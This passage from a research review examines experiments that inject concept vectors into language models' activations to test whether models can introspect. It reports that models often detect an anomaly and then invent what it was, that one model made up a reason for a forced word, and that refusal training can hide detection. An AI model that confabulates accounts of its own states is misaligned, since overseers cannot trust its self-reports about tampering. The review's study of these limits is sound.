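In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, when Qwen's answer reported a thought but named the wrong one, the word was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong answer from Llama, at 21.3%. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected content, their errors should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

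The correct guesses look more like the result of ordinary steering. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but for injections in the second half of the network it mentioned the right concept much less. Apparently, when the injection continued, the vector kept steering the reply toward its word after the model had said "yes". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

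The online study of 14 models reached a similar result by naming the concept in the question. It injected "oceans", for example, and asked about either oceans or an unrelated word. The matching question did not move the answer towards "yes" significantly more than the mismatched one in any model.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that a model's predictions can carry some information about which concept was injected. After ending the injection, they listed nine concepts in random order and asked the model for the number of the injected one, so a vector that promotes the word "love" wouldn't also promote the digit that stands for love on that trial. With the explanatory document, the model's predictions at layer 62 carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17, compared with 0.61 bits without the document.

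Some of the individual scores overstate the model's ability. It picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the right answer, but it also picked it 43% of the time overall. The result for "love" is more convincing, because the model picked it 38.9% of the time when it was right and less than 5% of the time overall. The model almost never identified cats or bread.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that traces of the injected concept persist and influence a later choice, not that the model recognises them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and also report that the model's choices were most informative with a prompt on which it detected injections no better than chance. A model can therefore use an injected concept without reporting the injection, and it can also report an injection when it cannot identify the concept.

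### An altered state or an altered input?

Even if a model reliably detected changes to its activations and named them correctly, that would not settle the third claim. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The input must not reveal the answer, and the result must require the model to represent its own representations, so that a simpler explanation would predict a different result.

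Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so success did not require access to the activations. In the other, which resembles Lindsey's, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish it from manipulation of the input text. Singh and colleagues conclude that models detect anomalies in general, not interference with their internal states specifically.

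Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a strange input also produces strange activations. A model that confuses a strange input with a direct change to its activations may have access to those activations and be wrong only about what caused them. This is a fair defence of the claim that models detect changes, but on this account they don't identify the source, which matters to anyone who wants a model to report tampering.

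In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated word, such as "bread", while the model read a sentence. The model could name the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence when asked to. All the models did better than chance at both tasks, so the injection evidently had not just overwritten the text. But these tasks require the model to keep two pieces of information apart, which is easier than judging which of them came from outside.

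In the other experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word, the models called it an accident less often, and Opus 4.1 made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting the vector later, during the question, had no similar effect. This is some of the best evidence that a model uses its earlier activations to answer, because the task doesn't ask it to introspect, and both the content and the timing of the injection matter. The models might be using a record of what they intended to say. Or they might be checking whether "bread" fits what came before, since the injection would make it seem to fit.

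### Shiller's review and the strongest reply

Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection, and how training models to deny having mental states affects their answers. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, which weakens the case for introspection generally. This doesn't prove that models can't introspect. The most promising candidates are company models that outsiders can't edit, so Shiller thinks their developers now have to show that those models differ from open ones.

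The strongest evidence on the other side came out months before the review. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in two open models, mainly Gemma3-27B. With three versions of the prompt, the models detected some injections and never reported one that wasn't there. One version included a false statement that injections were rare and a request to be conservative.

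Macar and colleagues then tested whether some concept vectors simply point towards "yes". If they did, reversing a vector that produced a "yes" should produce a "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. They also split each concept's vector into a component along the direction that separated detected from undetected concepts and a remainder. Replacing the component with that of an undetected concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing the remainder instead lowered it to 44.4%.

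They traced detection to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" by default. The other responds to disturbances in many different directions and suppresses the gates. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

Their comparison of training stages is harder to interpret. Before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. Only the post-trained model could distinguish the two kinds of trial. Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges in post-training. But the lost-confidence account predicts the same pattern, because an injection can't much reduce the confidence of a model that is already undecided, as Gemma was before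 it was trained to give a firm "no".

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with that account. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model that had merely become undecided should not say "yes" to nearly two-thirds of injections. The result also suggests that training a model to refuse hides some of its ability to detect injections, so a denial is not good evidence that the model detected nothing.

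Macar and colleagues make a good case that these models detect injections by a real mechanism that is more than a vector that promotes the answer "yes". But a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance by turning off a default "no" is close to what Singh and colleagues mean by a general anomaly detector. The circuit is specific to questions about the model's own state only if the gates behave differently when the question is about another model, or about having hands. Lindsey checked the highest-scoring Claude models for a yes-bias by counting their affirmative answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic could meet much of Shiller's challenge by measuring the logits in those models too, and by using control questions as close to the real one as Lederman and Mahowald's.
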